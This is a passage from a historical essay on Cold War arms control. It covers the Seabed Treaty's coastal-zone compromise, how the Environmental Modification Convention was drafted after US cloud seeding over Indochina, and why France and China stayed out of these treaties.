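The clause covers territorial seas, contiguous zones, the seabed and continental shelves. It allowed the United States to accept a 12-mile line for weapons while still recognising only three miles of territorial sea, and a Latin American state to sign without giving up its claim to 200 miles. Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, the seabed treaty did not bar governments from making new claims or extending existing ones while it was in force.

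The disclaimer in Article IV protected a government's legal position, but it could not prevent every practical conflict. Suppose a state claimed 200 miles of territorial sea. The treaty's coastal exemption still ended at 12 miles, and beyond that line other parties could observe activities on the seabed under the freedom of the high seas. The coastal state did not regard those waters as high seas, so it might think a foreign ship needed its permission to observe there. Article IV left open who was right, but the treaty would still have encouraged other parties to send ships there.

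The compromise also depended on the treaty's narrow scope. Italy accepted 12 miles for a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but said it would have to reconsider the limit if a later agreement covered other weapons. The Netherlands agreed that the area might need review. Banning more kinds of weapons would therefore have reopened the dispute over the boundary, even among American allies.

### The states that objected

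The American options paper had predicted that some states would oppose the treaty, whatever boundary it used, to protect their positions on sovereignty. The Assembly's vote in December 1970 fits this prediction. Three Latin American states, El Salvador, Peru and Ecuador, were among the four governments that opposed the treaty or abstained. All three had belonged to the Ad Hoc Committee, where the Latin American group had refused to endorse principles that might weaken the 200-mile claims. None of them had a seat on the Geneva committee at the time. FAS does not explain their votes, but their maritime claims are the most likely reason.

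Argentina and Brazil, which did have seats, had more influence on the text. Both signed on 3 September 1971, nearly seven months after the treaty opened for signature, but the UK government's status list shows that Argentina ratified only in 1983 and Brazil in 1988. Argentina sent a diplomatic note with its signature even though the separately defined seabed zone had been its idea. Uruguay signed on the first day but had not ratified by April 1996, according to *Status of the Seabed Disarmament Treaty*. These delays may have had other causes, but they suggest that the disclaimer did not make the treaty very attractive to the region.

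### The slower negotiation over ownership

The debate over ownership continued in New York. In December 1969, while the joint draft was also before the Assembly, its First Committee approved four resolutions on the seabed, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Adopts Four Draft Resolutions on Peaceful Uses of the Sea-Bed* (1969). In December 1970, the month it commended the weapons treaty, the Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources were the common heritage of mankind. The declaration was not binding and did not specify where national jurisdiction ended.

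Governments took up the question of who owns the seabed at the law-of-the-sea conference, which lasted from 1973 to 1982. They concluded the convention at Montego Bay, Jamaica, on 10 December 1982, and it entered into force on 16 November 1994, according to i-law's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, 1982*. Malta's foreign ministry's *How one Maltese diplomat gave the world the law of the sea* puts its entry into force 27 years after Pardo's speech. By then, the weapons treaty had been in force for 22 years.

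The convention gives coastal states a territorial sea of 12 miles and an economic zone of up to 200. Their rights over the continental shelf can extend further. Beyond these limits the seabed is the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica regulates mining there. The Authority is a narrower version of the agency Malta proposed, which would have controlled all seabed activities. It has issued exploration contracts but has not authorised any commercial mining, which Pardo had expected to be possible within about a decade.

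### Did separation help or hurt the smaller states?

The best argument for keeping the two issues separate is that doing so produced a treaty less than two years after the first Soviet draft. If the ban had been part of the law-of-the-sea convention, it might not have taken effect until 1994, and it might not have bound the United States, which has never ratified the convention, largely because of objections to its rules on seabed mining. But the speed mattered less than it appears, because according to the American options paper, there were no plans to put nuclear weapons on the seabed.

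A combined negotiation would also have been difficult because the alliances differed by subject. Most developing countries wanted a broad military ban, as the Soviet Union did until August 1969. But the Soviet Union would not accept even basic legal principles for the seabed, while some Asian and African states had supported a Western statement of such principles.

The separation arguably deprived states without navies of their best source of leverage. The United States badly wanted passage through straits, which it could not secure without the coastal states. In a combined negotiation, those states might have offered passage in exchange for a wider ban or for notice of foreign equipment on their continental shelves. American officials' fear of losing control to the larger committee suggests that they took such pressure seriously. Once the weapons treaty was finished, coastal states could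 still bargain over straits and resources, and they won their 200-mile economic zones, but they had much less chance of reopening the military question.

The smaller states probably could not have won a complete military ban even in a combined negotiation. Sisco thought that only consensus could bring real progress on the seabed, and that majority votes risked an open split between rich and poor countries. A majority could have written a treaty that outlawed American listening equipment, but the United States would almost certainly have refused to join. The smaller states more plausibly lost a chance at lesser concessions, such as advance notice of military activity on their continental shelves.

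## How was the Environmental Modification Convention drafted, and what did other states change?

The convention began with American attempts to make rain over Indochina. After these became public, the US Senate called for a treaty against such methods, and in 1974 the two superpowers agreed to discuss restrictions. The Soviet Union then proposed a very broad ban at the United Nations, but a year later it and the United States submitted identical, narrower drafts, built around a threshold of harm that came from the Pentagon. In 1976 other governments could not remove the threshold, but they got it defined at a fairly low level, moved a misleading list of examples out of the treaty, and added a committee of experts and review conferences.

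### Rain-making over Indochina

Cloud seeding means scattering particles in a cloud so that more of its moisture falls as rain. Between March 1967 and 1972, American aircraft flew 2,602 seeding missions from a base in Thailand, according to Ann Arbor District Library's *Weather Warfare In Southeast Asia*, a 1974 press report. The Pentagon said the missions had raised local rainfall by up to 30 per cent, but according to later accounts the results were negligible.

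Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island asked the Pentagon about the programme, and after three months the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, replied that the information was classified. Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* reports that Pell then published the correspondence, and that two months later he and 13 other senators introduced a resolution against geophysical warfare and research into it. On 18 April 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told the Senate that the United States had never done this "over North Vietnam". His answer did not cover Laos, where American aircraft had been seeding clouds.

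Histories disagree about when the Senate adopted a resolution. Some say July 1972, but the Federation of American Scientists gives 1973, which fits the other records better. By the spring of 1972, Pell had only introduced his first resolution. The Nixon administration renounced climate modification as a weapon in July 1972, and historians may have confused this with the Senate's adoption of the resolution. The State Department was still deciding how to answer Pell after Senate hearings in September 1973. Its diplomats did not yet know everything the military had done. Pollack, a department official, advised Henry Kissinger, the new secretary of state, that the department could not analyse the problem usefully without all the classified information.

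The Senate's resolution called for an international agreement against using "any environmental or geophysical modification activity as a weapon of war". On 25 January 1974 Pell's subcommittee held its first hearing of the year on the subject. The same day, Kissinger, who was also the president's national security adviser, asked the Pentagon for a study of the military uses of weather modification. Pentagon witnesses described the rain-making to the subcommittee at a closed hearing on 20 March.

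*Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* reported in August 1974 that the only environmental modification techniques that were operational or nearly so were clearing certain fogs and altering some rainfall. Steering storms was mostly theoretical. The Pentagon had two operational programmes, both for clearing fog. Extra rain might still be useful in battle, for example to wash away an enemy's temporary bridges.

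### The summit agreement and the Soviet draft

The Soviet Union initiated the superpower talks by suggesting that the communiqué of the July 1974 summit include an agreement to discuss a ban, according to *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*. On 3 July Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, promised talks on "the most effective measures possible" against the dangers of environmental warfare. Kissinger told Gromyko that month that the United States could not accept a total ban.

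On 7 August, five weeks after the summit, Gromyko wrote to the UN Secretary-General to raise the subject at the UN. The U.S. House of Representatives printed his letter with its hearings on weather modification. On 24 September the Soviet delegation introduced a draft resolution and a complete draft convention in the General Assembly. The bilateral talks had not yet started, and the American government had not decided what it wanted from them.

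Kissinger had hoped to prevent such a debate. The State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* of 28 August quote him as saying that the bilateral talks were "being used as a device to block discussion of this issue at the UN". By October his advisers thought it was too late. Elliott and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From David Elliott of the National Security Council Staff*, doubted that Moscow could or would "put the cat back into the bag". They objected to the Soviet proposal for four reasons:

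- It was broader than Washington had envisaged.
- It could restrict civilian work on the environment.
- It opened the subject to every UN member before the two powers had explored it together.
- It assumed that the result had to be an international convention.

The main difficulty was the breadth of the Soviet draft. In its first article, states promised not to develop meteorological, geophysical or other scientific means of influencing the environment for military purposes, and never to use or prepare to use them. The second article listed what this covered, including some very old methods of war, such as changing the natural state of rivers and lakes to cause floods or drought, disturbing the land to cause erosion, and burning vegetation. An army that set fire to a forest to drive out its enemy could have broken this treaty.

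Yakov Malik, who presented the draft for Moscow, warned of speculative dangers such as redirected hurricanes, holes in the ozone layer and fields of sound that would drive people mad. He also spoke of familiar ones, the "herbicides, defoliants and fire storms" that had destroyed forests, and of the slow recovery of the damaged areas of Vietnam. The reference to Vietnam embarrassed the United States, which was probably part of its purpose.

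American officials could only guess at Soviet motives. William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, said he did not understand why Moscow wanted an agreement. Kissinger offered three explanations: the Soviets had wanted something to sign at the summit, they were behind in the technology and worried about American work, or they had found something and wanted to stop the United States from following. He thought one of the first two was more likely. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department adviser, suggested that the Soviets did not want to spend billions on projects that might have no application.

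In December the General Assembly referred the matter to the CCD in Geneva and asked it to agree on a convention. The vote was 126 to none with five abstentions, including one by the United States, according to the Carnegie Council's *environmental war*. State Department officials explained they were not sure a convention was better than a declaration of principles or a series of bilateral agreements.

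### A threshold from the Pentagon

While the Soviet Union was preparing its draft, American agencies were arguing over three options: accepting no limits, banning only techniques with large effects, or banning every hostile use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no limits. The Office of the Secretary of Defense supported the second option and supplied its wording, which would ban military use of techniques "having long-lasting, widespread, or severe effects".

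In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that the wording would rule out every hostile use of environmental modification "except for tactical fog or precipitation modification". The Pentagon wanted to keep these two techniques, which were the only ones that worked. The State Department and ACDA wanted to ban them too. They argued that other countries were more likely to accept a rule that allowed only peaceful uses, and that such a rule might be the only basis for a successful negotiation.

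Kissinger thought the Pentagon's military argument for keeping rain-making was not very strong, even after six years of operations in Southeast Asia. He warned Ford that critics would accuse the United States of banning everything "except the things we know how to do and have done". At the August meeting he had pressed officials to say what the second option would prohibit. They mentioned tidal waves and earthquakes, but one official said an earthquake would be possible only if "the enemy moves onto the fault first". Kissinger concluded that the practical difference between the second and third options was negligible.

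He recommended the Pentagon's option anyway, partly because a wider ban would be harder to verify. Other countries might notice a technique that changed a region's climate, but they might never detect an air force clearing fog from a runway or seeding a few clouds. He also expected Washington could accept a wider ban later if the Soviets pressed for one. Ford agreed, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* (1974) made the threshold official policy on 15 October.

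The threshold therefore had two purposes, but the United States later defended only one in public. When its delegate, Joseph Martin, introduced the American draft in August 1975, he said that smaller, shorter or less severe activities were harder to verify and that the treaty should focus on the gravest dangers. Both arguments were reasonable, but he did not mention the tactical options that the Pentagon had wanted to preserve.

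### From the Soviet draft to identical drafts

The United States and the Soviet Union held their first round of bilateral talks in Moscow in the autumn of 1974. In a joint press statement, summarised in the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*, they agreed to continue after a "working interval". They met again on 24 February 1975. By then the United States had given the Soviets its own draft convention, though it had still not decided whether a convention was the best solution.

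The talks could easily have ended in rival drafts. The State Department's *Telegram 46628 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1975) reports that the leader of the Soviet team had implied that Moscow would submit its 1974 text in Geneva whatever happened in the bilateral talks. American delegates were to avoid promoting interest in that text and to tell anyone who asked that parts of it were unacceptable. They were also to keep the discussion on "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", the Pentagon's formula, whose three terms appear in the same order in the final treaty.

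When the CCD met in March, Roshchin said that it had the Soviet draft before it. Most delegations knew little about the subject and depended on the two powers for expertise. *Telegram 2490 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* calls the Soviet draft "troublesome and unacceptable". By the end of the spring session, America's allies wanted an American draft to compete with it, and Kissinger approved submitting one.

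The committee discussed the subject with experts that summer, before it had seen the superpowers' draft. Canada circulated a study of possible techniques, and Sweden condensed it into a list. Both included things armies could already do, such as burning vegetation, starting avalanches and diverting rivers. These papers influenced how other delegates read the draft.

On 21 August 1975, near the end of the session, Roshchin and Martin each submitted a draft convention with the same title. The two powers had settled the text in a third round of talks. It is unclear why the Soviet Union gave up its own version. It may have preferred a narrow treaty that included the United States to a broad one that did not, and a narrow text also restricted its own forces less.

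The way they presented the drafts confused people. Martin and the chairman both called the Soviet text "parallel" to Martin's. According to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Eighty-Fourth Meeting* (1975), India's delegate, Mishra, said he could not compare the drafts because he had one in English and the other in Russian. He asked whether this was a joint initiative. Roshchin replied that the texts were "absolutely identical and equally authentic", which did not fully answer the question.

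The table compares the original Soviet draft with the text of August 1975 and the final convention.

| Subject | Soviet draft, 1974 | Identical drafts, August 1975 | Final text, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts prohibited | Development, preparation and use | Hostile use, and helping others to engage in it | Same as 1975 |
| Minimum scale | None | "Widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects | Same words, with agreed measures in an Understanding |
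| Examples | Flooding, erosion and burning vegetation, among others | Earthquakes, tsunamis, changes in weather and climate, and upsets in a region's ecological balance, among others, listed in Article II | Much the same list, moved to an Understanding that says it is not exhaustive |

The 1975 text was mainly American. It used the Pentagon's threshold, left out the ordinary methods of war that the Soviet list had included, and did not ban research or development. Martin said a research ban would be ineffective because so much of the work had both civilian and military uses. All the American agencies had opposed limits on research the year before. The Soviet Union got the multilateral convention it had proposed, a form Washington had doubted. Moscow had also started the process twice, at the summit and at the UN, so the American wording does not mean the treaty was an American initiative.

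### The fight over examples and the threshold

The United States opened the 1976 session by urging the CCD to "make every effort" to finish the convention, according to the State Department's *Telegram 1126 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1976). A dispute over procedure that spring decided how the committee would negotiate. The State Department's *Telegram 3110 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reports that the Soviets vigorously opposed Mexico's proposal for a permanent negotiating subcommittee, which they saw as an attack on the co-chairmanship. The Americans also opposed it but were willing to accept a temporary working group, which the committee then set up. The group could consider any change a delegation proposed to the identical texts.

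Many delegations disliked the examples in Article II of the 1975 draft, which defined environmental modification as manipulating natural processes "so as to cause such effects as" earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in the ozone layer. A reader could easily conclude that the treaty covered only disasters on this scale. Gerhard Schlaich of West Germany did not want the examples to give the impression of "the world of science fiction". Argentina's delegate, Berasategui, asked for examples that meant something to countries without advanced technology. Sweden and Pakistan also wanted more realistic ones, and Mongolia, a Soviet ally, said it preferred the list in the 1974 Soviet draft.

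Inga Thorsson of Sweden criticized the list more precisely, saying that it made the threshold of the whole treaty seem higher than it was. Martin replied that the drafters had chosen phenomena so large that causing them would always break the treaty. An act not on the list could also break it, but a complainant would have to show that its effects were widespread, long-lasting or severe.

The wording still had to reflect that explanation. Some delegations proposed moving the list to an annex, but the negotiators could not agree on its legal status. In the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Sixth Meeting* (1976), the Soviet delegate, Likhachev, describes the compromise, which moved the list from Article II to a separate Understanding. This widened the definition, because Article II now covers any deliberate manipulation of natural processes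 that changes the Earth or outer space, with no examples to narrow it.

The critics wanted familiar examples, such as burning forests and diverting rivers, but neither the convention nor the Understanding includes them. Later readers have therefore disagreed about whether the convention covers simple methods.

The threshold itself was harder to change. Likhachev said frankly that agreement on Article I had not been easy, and that the main differences were about these words. Several delegations asked what they meant, so Martin gave the American interpretation in April 1976. The working group then drafted an agreed version, which became the Understanding on Article I:

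- "Widespread" means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season.
- "Severe" means seriously or significantly disrupting or harming people's lives, natural and economic resources, or other assets.

The first two definitions are almost the same as Martin's, but the third sets a lower threshold. Martin had required a "very serious disruption" of the environment that caused "very serious damage or injury to persons or property". The agreed text drops "very", covers harm that is only "significant", and mentions natural and economic resources. A government could therefore complain about the loss of a forest or a fishery even if nobody was hurt. This was probably the most useful change to the threshold, although it appears only in the Understanding.

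The other two Understandings matter less. The one on Article III says that the convention does not cover whether a peaceful use of these techniques is lawful under other rules. The one on Article VIII lets review conferences consider amendments.

### What the United States said about herbicides

American forces had sprayed large areas of Vietnamese forest with herbicides such as Agent Orange. Spraying plants from an aircraft requires no advanced science, so it was a good test of whether the convention covered existing methods. The British delegate asked whether the convention would prohibit using herbicides to upset a region's ecological balance.

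Martin answered on 20 April 1976 that, in the American view, the treaty would prohibit using herbicides if they were the means of destruction and the effects were widespread, long-lasting or severe. He added that upsetting a region's ecological balance, meaning the equilibrium in the numbers and proportions of its plant and animal species, would be "at a minimum, a widespread effect". On this reading, a large defoliation campaign against another party would break the treaty, but clearing the vegetation around a military camp would not.

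The United States gave up little by making the statement, because Ford had already decided to renounce the first use of herbicides in war, except in certain circumstances, to persuade the Senate to approve the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological weapons. The statement was only an American interpretation, given in reply to one question, but nobody at the conference contradicted it, and the parties relied on it when they returned to the subject in 1992.

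Martin's general explanation of Article II also allowed simple methods to count as environmental modification. In August 1975 he had said that the treaty covered effects a state intended to produce in nature, not incidental damage such as bomb craters and vehicle exhaust. This distinction depends on the purpose of an act, not on how advanced the technology is. He probably would not have needed to exclude exhaust if he had thought that only futuristic techniques counted.

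### Applying the measures to a flood and to fog

Suppose two parties to the convention are at war, and one diverts a river to flood the other's farmland. The water covers 400 square kilometres and drains away after ten days, but it destroys 2,000 houses and the year's harvest.

- **Area:** 400 square kilometres is "several hundred", so the effects are widespread.
- **Duration:** ten days is much shorter than a season, so the flood itself is not long-lasting, although damage to the soil might be.
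- **Severity:** the loss of homes and crops is serious harm to economic resources, so the effects are severe.

Any one of the three would be enough, so the attacker would break the treaty even if it flooded only 20 square kilometres, provided the harm was still serious. The flood also meets the other conditions, because the diversion is deliberate and hostile, and the water does the damage. The attacker's best defence would be that diverting a river is not an environmental modification technique. Article II does not settle this as clearly as the Soviet draft would have, but several delegations in 1975 and 1976 thought such methods counted.

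The convention would allow the same state to clear fog from ten square kilometres around an enemy airfield for three hours so that its pilots could see their targets. The area and the duration are both far below the measures, and clearing the fog does not seriously harm anyone or anything by itself. The bombs may cause terrible damage, but they are the means of destruction, not the clearing of the fog. The Pentagon wanted this to be allowed.

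It is less clear whether the convention prohibits rain-making. One afternoon of seeding over a single road would probably be too small to count. A campaign like the one in Indochina might cover several hundred square kilometres for a whole rainy season, which would meet both the area and duration measures. The Understanding on Article II also lists changes in weather patterns, including precipitation, among the phenomena that are always prohibited. To defend such a campaign, the United States would have had to argue that the extra rain did not change a pattern, or that muddy roads were not "destruction, damage or injury". The Pentagon had wanted to keep tactical rain-making available, but the agreed measures seem to allow only small operations.

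A Dutch delegate, van der Zee, reached a similar conclusion when the General Assembly's First Committee debated the treaty. He had looked for hostile acts the convention would still permit and found only small ones, such as making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border. He gave less weight to the problem of proof. A state accused of causing a drought could say the drought was natural, and its accuser would need evidence of both the act and its effects.

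### A committee of experts and other additions

The 1975 draft offered little to a government in that position. Under Article V, as under the seabed treaty, the government could consult the suspected state and then complain to the Security Council, where the two powers each had a veto. Most countries also lacked the scientists and instruments to investigate unusual weather.

The working group added a consultative committee of experts. Any party can ask it to meet, and all parties may take part. The committee establishes facts and gives expert opinions, but it does not decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. It may request information from governments and international organisations. Likhachev said decisions on disputed questions belonged to the Security Council. A state can use the committee's findings to support a complaint there, or drop the matter if its suspicion was mistaken. The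 state can also go to existing bodies first, such as the World Meteorological Organization.

The seabed treaty referred only vaguely to UN procedures, but in the Environmental Modification Convention the two powers accepted a named body with its own rules in an annex. This body still could not protect a country from a Security Council veto, and no one could force a suspected state to give it evidence.

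Other governments also secured several smaller changes:

- Article III gained a paragraph on exchanging scientific information about peaceful uses, similar to one in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Some delegations had wanted specific duties to cooperate, but the negotiators decided that these did not belong in an arms control treaty.
- Article VIII provided for conferences to review how the convention was working.
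- The Soviet delegation confirmed that the promise to help a victim of a violation meant medical, rescue or other humanitarian aid. Military help would remain a matter for the UN Charter.

Some delegations wanted to ban environmental warfare against anyone, including states outside the treaty, but they did not succeed. The majority argued that a government would have no reason to join if it received the same protection without joining. This argument makes sense for a bargain between states, but it is harder to defend for a treaty whose stated aims include protecting mankind and the environment.

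### The vote in December 1976

On 2 September 1976 Likhachev recommended the revised text to the CCD. Mexico submitted a working paper on the scope of the prohibition the same day, so the dispute over what the treaty should cover was still unresolved. The committee sent the convention to New York with its annual report.

Its supporters there had to defend the threshold again. In a statement held by the Ford Presidential Library, the United States insisted that the convention "absolutely prohibited" causing any of the listed phenomena as a means of harming another party, and that there could be "no dispute on this point". It also described the negotiations as genuinely multilateral. The Dutch delegate Kooijmans agreed that the text was considerably better than the August 1975 version. Bulgaria, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands supported the text partly because the parties could correct any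 shortcomings at later reviews.

On 10 December, the General Assembly voted 96 to 8, with 30 abstentions, to refer the convention to all member states to consider, sign and ratify, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Nobody had voted against the space treaty in 1966, and four governments had opposed the seabed treaty or abstained in 1970. The 38 governments that withheld their support in 1976 may not all have objected to the threshold, since many non-aligned states were also unhappy with how the CCD worked. But the two powers had already agreed on the treaty's central rule when they brought it to the committee, and sixteen months of discussion produced official definitions of the rule's three adjectives without changing any of them.

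## Why did France and China stay out?

France and China both had nuclear weapons, but neither took part in the Geneva negotiations on the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD. France chose to leave its seat empty and by 2015 had still joined neither treaty, though it had helped draft the Outer Space Treaty and did join that one. China's communist government had no place at the UN until October 1971 and then rejected disarmament talks led by the superpowers, but it eventually joined all three treaties.

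### What each country did

Histories often say that a country "abstained" from these treaties, which can mean that its government left a committee seat empty and so lost influence over the wording, abstained in a General Assembly vote, refused to sign the finished treaty, or joined it only years later.

France left its seat empty during the seabed negotiations, abstained when the General Assembly voted on the treaty, and refused to sign it. Beijing had no seat or vote because the government in Taiwan represented China at the UN.

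*Désarmement ou « Arms Control »* (Klein, 1972), a study of French policy, gives the date France ratified the space treaty. China's date for the seabed treaty comes from the UK Government, a depositary of that treaty, and its dates for the other two treaties come from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Mampaey (2015), writing for the Belgian peace research group GRIP, lists France among the states outside ENMOD.

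| Treaty | France | China (Beijing) |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Took part in the drafting; deposited its ratification on 5 August 1970 | Outside the UN during the drafting; acceded in December 1983 |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Left its Geneva seat empty; abstained in the Assembly in December 1970; never signed | Outside the UN during the drafting; acceded on 28 February 1991 |
| ENMOD, 1976 | Left its Geneva seat empty; still outside in November 2015 | In the UN, but not on the Geneva committee; acceded in June 2005 |

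### De Gaulle's empty chair

France had been active in disarmament talks in the 1950s. In October 1959 its delegate, Jules Moch, proposed that states stop adding to their missiles and other vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, and later ban them. Inspectors could no longer be sure of finding every hidden stock of nuclear material, but they could still count vehicles. President Charles de Gaulle adopted the idea the next month. The United States and the Soviet Union did not take it up. According to Klein, they preferred to manage the balance between their own arsenals.

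When the ENDC first met in 1962, France stayed away. Its government said that nuclear disarmament had to come first and that only the powers directly responsible could usefully negotiate it. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes France's absence as a protest against the presence of non-nuclear states on the committee, including the eight non-aligned members.

De Gaulle gave further reasons at a press conference on 15 May 1962. He expected the committee to produce a ban on nuclear tests, which would confirm the existing powers' monopoly and obstruct France's own military programme. He also saw little chance of persuading the two superpowers to disarm, and compared the delegates in Geneva to the chorus of old men in an ancient tragedy, who can only lament.

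His alternative was a conference of the four nuclear powers, which he proposed in 1962 and again in July 1963. After China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, he made the same proposal to its prime minister, Zhou Enlai. But he offered no agenda or plan in 1962, so it is hard to know how much he expected from the conference.

By October 1971 France's emphasis had changed. Its foreign minister told a senator that the Geneva committee was "in the hands of the two superpowers" and could become a real instrument of disarmament only if it was reformed and China took part. France had now complained both that the committee included too many countries and that two of them ran it. These complaints are consistent if France wanted a small meeting of nuclear powers in which it had equal standing.

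Klein largely shared the French view of the superpowers' agreements, but he doubted that reform alone would bring France back. The committee was likely to discuss a complete test ban, and France was still testing in the Pacific. In June 1972 the UN conference on the environment condemned those tests. He thought France was unlikely to agree to go to Geneva to face accusations over them.

### The French case against the Seabed Treaty

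French governments wanted disarmament to reduce the weapons that states already had. CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European history, summarises their aims as limits on producing nuclear material and weapons, cuts in existing stockpiles and the elimination of long-range delivery systems. A treaty that banned weapons nobody had deployed met none of these aims.

De Gaulle had mocked such promises in September 1963. He said that many states that signed the test ban could not have carried out a test anyway, and compared them to people who would happily declare that they had no plans to go to the Moon.

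In August 1968 the French government applied this view to the seabed. It doubted that states could agree on a separate measure there, because it considered disarmament "a global matter". Two months later Michel Debré, the foreign minister, told the General Assembly that serious agreements on the peaceful use of space and the seabed should accompany wider disarmament. So France was open to regulating the seabed, but it did not want a seabed treaty to replace nuclear disarmament.

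France criticised the joint draft in November 1969, at a special session of the UN seabed committee. Its representative, Chayet, said that the text was not a disarmament measure and that its verification rules were discriminatory. Another French delegate, Mattéi, explained the objections more fully in New York on 9 November 1970:

- The treaty did not reserve the seabed exclusively for peaceful purposes.
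- It took too little account of coastal states' need to organise their defence in the shallow waters off their shores.
- It had no truly international system of control.

Mattéi also described the treaty France would have preferred. It would have removed all military activity from the seabed outside a coastal zone. Inside the zone, the coastal state could have organised its defence as it wished. The zone would have covered the shallows and extended at least 12 miles from shore, but its outer limit was still to be settled.

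France therefore wanted a broader ban than the superpowers did, and a potentially larger coastal exemption. The coastal objection is the hardest to understand, because the treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction and so left France free to install conventional defences at any distance from its coast. Mattéi may have been more concerned about what foreign navies could put there. Canada had similar worries and had proposed its own security zone.

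Most small and medium-sized states made similar criticisms, and a nuclear power's support would have helped the non-aligned members in Geneva. But Mattéi presented the French alternative more than two months after the committee had approved the final text. Even if France had taken its seat, it might not have won a broader ban, since the United States would not accept one, but it could have proposed amendments while the text was still being negotiated.

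### A ban without the treaty

France's response to the Biological Weapons Convention helps to explain its reasons. The convention also came out of the Geneva committee after a Soviet-American compromise. The General Assembly approved it in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining. France refused the treaty, but its parliament passed a law, dated 9 June 1972, that prohibited developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons.

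A French parliamentary report set out the government's objections. The convention barely mentioned chemical weapons, which states actually held in large quantities. It had no effective international inspection, which set a bad precedent. Any permanent member of the Security Council could also veto a complaint. This last objection sounds odd from France, a permanent member that could have used the veto to protect itself.

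Communist and Socialist deputies used the debate to attack the policy of leaving France's seat empty. Several senators tried to tie the law to joining the convention, but their amendments were ruled out on procedural grounds. A minister replied that joining would weaken France's position, because the national law imposed obligations that the convention did not.

France's reasons for staying out of ENMOD are less clear. Its objections to the earlier treaties would apply to this one too, because it came from the same committee, destroyed no weapons and made the Security Council the last resort for complaints. They might explain why France did not sign in the 1970s, but they explain less well why it was still outside decades later. In 2015 Mampaey found that France and Israel were the only nuclear-armed states outside the convention, and thought this awkward for France, which was hosting that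 year's climate conference. Croatia, Latvia and Malta were the only other EU members that had neither signed nor joined.

### Why France accepted the space treaty

The Outer Space Treaty had several of the weaknesses that France later criticised in the seabed text. It did not reduce any arsenal, and its rules on peaceful use and inspection did not cover orbit. Yet France sat on COPUOS, argued for a treaty covering all of outer space, and ratified the final text.

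The forum for the Outer Space Treaty was different, at least formally, because neither superpower chaired COPUOS and it was not a disarmament body. France also had a space programme. In 1966 its ambassador to Mexico described the work of its space centre in French Guiana as testing space rockets and launching satellites. The treaty protected the freedom to do such work and did not restrict ballistic missiles. France was already a party to the Antarctic Treaty, so it had no general objection to keeping weapons out of a new area. It seems to have been more willing to join when a treaty also gave it rights in a place where it was active.

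### China's road into the treaties

Beijing could not have negotiated any of the texts before October 1971. In 1963 it denounced the test ban as a fraud meant to preserve the signatories' nuclear monopoly. After its own first test in October 1964, it called for a summit of all countries to prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons completely.

France wanted the nuclear powers to meet alone, but China objected. In June 1971 Moscow proposed a conference of the five nuclear powers, and Paris accepted the next day. China refused on 30 July, arguing that nuclear states had no right to decide questions that affected every country. It also wanted the United States and the Soviet Union first to promise never to use nuclear weapons, to dismantle their foreign bases and to bring their troops home. Relations between Beijing and Moscow were very bad, and *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, accused the Chinese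 government of hypocrisy.

The Soviet Union then proposed a disarmament conference open to all states, which was close to what China had asked for. But in November 1971 the Chinese delegate, Qiao Guanhua, told the General Assembly that without commitments from the superpowers the conference would become a permanent club for empty talk. China voted for a compromise resolution that asked only for a study of the idea. It also hinted that it would not join a Geneva committee dominated by the two powers. France had made its return conditional on China's participation, so each country's absence helped to prolong the other's.

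China joined much later, and the order in which the treaties were negotiated does not fully explain when. It joined the Antarctic Treaty in June 1983, the space treaty that December and the convention on registering space objects in 1988. These dates suggest that it wanted to be part of the agreements governing areas where it was becoming active, although the list does not include its reasons.

When it joined the Seabed Treaty in 1991, China declared that nothing in the text affected its rights over its territorial sea or the adjacent waters and seabed. It also declared that Taiwan's signature and ratification in China's name were void. Taiwan had ratified in February 1972, four months after losing the UN seat. Brazil, Canada and India had also made declarations to protect their coastal rights, so a government with such concerns could still join.

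### Which explanation fits best?

France's objections to the forum explain why it left its seat empty better than they explain why it did not sign the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD. After the co-chairmanship ended in 1979, France could have joined both treaties without approving of the system that had produced them, but it did not.

France's wish to protect its young nuclear force is a strong explanation for its refusal to join the test ban. De Gaulle publicly made light of the treaty. According to Time's *Cold War*, he said it "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". But his foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told parliament in October 1963 that France alone would have had to sacrifice an essential part of its defence to join. China was about a year away from its first test, so it had a similar interest. This motive explains less about France's absence from the seabed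 and biological weapons treaties, because France is not known to have planned nuclear weapons on the seabed and had given up biological weapons by law. At most, its nuclear programme gave it a reason to avoid a committee where others would press it to stop testing.

France did care about the content of the treaties, but it applied its standards unevenly. It accepted a space treaty without international inspection, then criticised the seabed treaty for lacking it. It welcomed the Soviet-American talks on strategic arms in 1969 because, its spokesman said, they concerned only those two countries' weapons. Klein adds that limits on missile defences would make it easier for a medium-sized nuclear power to deter an attack.

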